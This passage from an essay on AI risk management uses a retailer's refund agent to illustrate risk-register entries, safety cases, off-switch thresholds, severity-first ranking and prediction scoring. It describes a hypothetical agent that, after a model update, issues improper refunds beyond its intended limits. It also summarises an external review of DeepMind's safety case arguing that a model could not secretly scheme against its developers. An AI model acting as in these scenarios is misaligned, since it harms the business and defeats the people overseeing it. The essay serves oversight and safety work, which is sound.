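- another firm reports a similar failure
- six months pass without a review

Some events require action before anyone has time to review an entry. At Knight Capital, the trading software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes. The register should state in advance when staff must switch the agent off, for example if refunds in any hour exceed three times the highest hourly total of the past 90 days. The retailer can test this rule on last year's logs to count the false alarms it would have caused. The shift manager needs the authority to do this without asking, and staff need to practise taking over the queue.

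### A safety case for the largest risks

For a system that could cause very large losses, one row is too short to explain why the firm thinks that it can go on using it. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a firm can safely use a system for a stated purpose. Nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft in Britain have long needed one. Lee and colleagues divide it into claims, arguments and evidence. The retailer's might begin like this:

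- Claim: the agent can't pay out more than $50,000 in any 24 hours.
- Argument: the limit is in the payment system, and the agent has no means of changing it.
- Evidence: testers made 500 attempts to exceed the limit and failed, and the log shows no change to it since.

The claim covers only refunds, so the retailer would need a new case before it let the agent change delivery addresses.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI developers' safety cases for relying too much on tests that found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. For the retailer, this means recording why it gave the agent the power to issue refunds at all.

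An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the adoption of safety cases in AI as limited and their suitability for general-purpose systems as contested. A safety case is easier to write for a refund agent with a fixed task and a payment limit.

### The retailer's entry, before and after

This is the scenario entry that replaces the original row. It assumes that staff caught 30 of 50 improper refunds that testers had planted.

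| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | None | Scenario |
| Description | AI agent issues improper refunds | A model update makes the agent accept false claims of lost parcels; customers share the trick; staff notice after two days |
| Likelihood | 3.7% a year | Not estimated; no such episode in two years of use |
| Impact | $4.2 million | $1.9 million to $8 million |
| Expected annual loss | $155,400 | Not estimated |
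| Evidence scores | None | Refunds 3, 3, 3, 2; lost customers 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Proposed safeguard | Staff check unusual refunds; $120,000 a year | The same |
| Effect of safeguard | Cuts likelihood by 60%; benefit $93,240 a year | Staff caught 30 of 50 planted refunds (range 45% to 74%) |
| Break-even probability | None | 2% to 15% a year |
| Response | Accept the risk; refuse the safeguard | Limit total refunds to $50,000 in 24 hours; try the checks for three months |
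| Reopen if | None | Model, instructions or limits change; near miss; similar failure elsewhere; six months pass |
| Switch off if | None | Refunds in an hour exceed three times the 90-day record |
| Predictions | None | Three, with dates |
| Owner | Head of customer service | The same, but finance must approve any rise in the limit |

The entry includes the two years without an episode as evidence, but they don't show that the likelihood is zero. The break-even probability is lowest if an episode costs $8 million and the checks stop 74% of the loss, and highest if it costs $1.9 million and they stop 45%. Staff who know the agent could reasonably put the likelihood anywhere between those two break-even values, so the entry doesn't support either buying the checks for a full year or refusing them. The retailer pays for a limit that works whatever the likelihood is, and for a trial that will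 improve the evidence.

The new entry gives counts, prices and limits exactly. A range calculated directly from a count, such as the catch rate's 45% to 74%, has two significant digits because it doesn't depend on anyone's guess. Other estimates, including the costs and the break-even probability, have one significant digit, or two if the first digit is 1, because rounding 1.4 to 1 would lower it by more than a quarter. The lower end of a range is rounded down and the upper end is rounded up, so that rounding never makes the range narrower than the evidence supports.

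### How a board can rank and budget

A board can rank these entries in two lists, but not in one. The first list ranks logged failures by average annual cost. The second ranks scenarios by worst credible cost, compared with what the firm could survive. Tested failures also go on the second list, with the upper bound beside the cost.

Gasiola and colleagues call a similar order "severity-first" and find it implicit in the EU AI Act. An assessor first judges how bad the harm would be, and estimates its probability only if the harm is severe enough. Ranking by expected loss can put an extreme but improbable harm among the minimal risks. Severity-first ranking has the opposite weakness, because anyone can move an entry up the list by imagining a worse disaster. The firm therefore has to trace each cost to its limits and assumptions.

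The retailer's board might see these proposals:

| Entry | What the board sees | Proposal | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small overpayments | $160,000 to $600,000 a year | Compare every refund with the price of the order | $40,000 a year |
| Refund above the $100 limit | At most one attempt in 1,000 succeeds | Repeat the test after each update | $5,000 a year |
| False claims after an update | $1.9 million to $8 million if it happens | 24-hour limit and a trial of staff checks | $10,000 and $30,000 |

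If comparing refunds with order prices stops at least half of the overpayments, it saves $80,000 even at the bottom of the range, so the board can approve it without more evidence. The limit is one of the firm's minimum standards. The package costs $85,000 in the first year, less than the checks that the retailer originally refused.

The limit would also change the case for the checks by reducing the most the agent could pay out in two days to $100,000. With the other costs unchanged, the checks would then break even at a likelihood between 2% and 30%, so the board would have more reason to refuse them after the trial.

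Critics can fairly object that these entries can't be added into a single figure for what AI failures will cost next year. The old register had one only because it added numbers like the $155,400. The board can still add the average costs of logged failures, and it can add the worst costs of scenarios that share a cause, such as one model behind ten agents.

### Weak reasoning in written arguments

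Bad reasoning can be as hard to spot in prose as it is behind a precise number. Greenwell and colleagues had two reviewers read three real safety cases, two for European airspace and one for the Swiss waste store, and found flawed reasoning in all of them. In one airspace case, the reviewers flagged 29 different flaws, 15 by one and 18 by the other, with only four in common. Part of the difference arose because one reviewer stopped marking repeats of the same mistake. Even so, a firm that relies on a single reader will probably miss many flaws.

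AI safety cases have similar faults. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models couldn't cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. One premise was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found no worked examples supporting this premise, and cited as a counterexample the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers. They also found no definition of "severe harm" and no account of what behaviour would invalidate the case.

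The reviewers could find these gaps because DeepMind had published its reasoning step by step. Nobody could have reviewed the retailer's 3.7% this way. The review took six people about four person-months in total. That is far too much for a refund agent, but two colleagues could each spend an afternoon trying to show that the agent is unsafe.

Putting a number on confidence in the argument is not a good substitute. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods. They knew of little evidence that any method gave trustworthy results, and for nine of the methods they found an example that produced an implausible answer. Barrett and colleagues considered scoring DeepMind's evidence numerically, but judged the inputs too subjective and instead used five grades from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation".

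### Paper safety

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official review, describes the case's flaws in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the manufacturers without involving the crews and engineers who used the aircraft. The case left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

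The Haddon-Cave Review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes its conclusion that writing the safety case had become a "tick-box" exercise. A retailer could easily make the same assumption about an AI agent that has run for two years without a serious episode.

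Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable, but recommends renaming them "risk cases" so that the people writing them look for dangers instead of arguing that there are none. They should be short and easy to understand, and the organisation should write them itself, with a major role for front-line staff. At the retailer, the people who handle refunds should therefore help write the scenario. An auditor should also test the off switch, not just check that someone has filled in the field.

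Such checks seem to be uncommon in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes.

There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, report in *Safety Cases* that they found mostly interviews, opinions and accounts of single projects. They add that poor evidence doesn't show that the method fails, that most other safety activities have the same gap, and that it is more useful to compare safety cases with the alternatives. No study has compared a safety case with the retailer's alternative, a register row containing the figure 3.7%.

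### Keeping a record of predictions

Nobody can score "not estimated" after the event, and a vague scenario can seem to have foreseen almost anything. Each entry should therefore include a few predictions that will come true or not within months. The retailer's might be:

- 80%: the March audit of 3,000 conversations will find between 5 and 20 improper refunds.
- 80%: staff will notice the next planted fault within four hours.
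- 60%: the supplier will change the model before June.

With 20 entries, the retailer would have about 60 results a year. If only 11 of 20 predictions made with 80% confidence came true, that would be good evidence of overconfidence, because well-calibrated forecasters would do that badly only about 1% of the time. Someone other than the forecaster should judge the results.

These results measure the team's judgement about audits and suppliers, so good scores would only weakly support its views on a disaster that has never happened. But poor scores can show that the team is wrong about its own agent, and its estimates of costs and catch rates would then deserve less trust.

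The firm can check its scenarios more directly by keeping every old version of the register. After each incident or near miss, someone who didn't write the entries can check whether an earlier entry described its cause and path. If the retailer has 12 near misses in a year and its scenarios described only two of them, it is anticipating the wrong failures.
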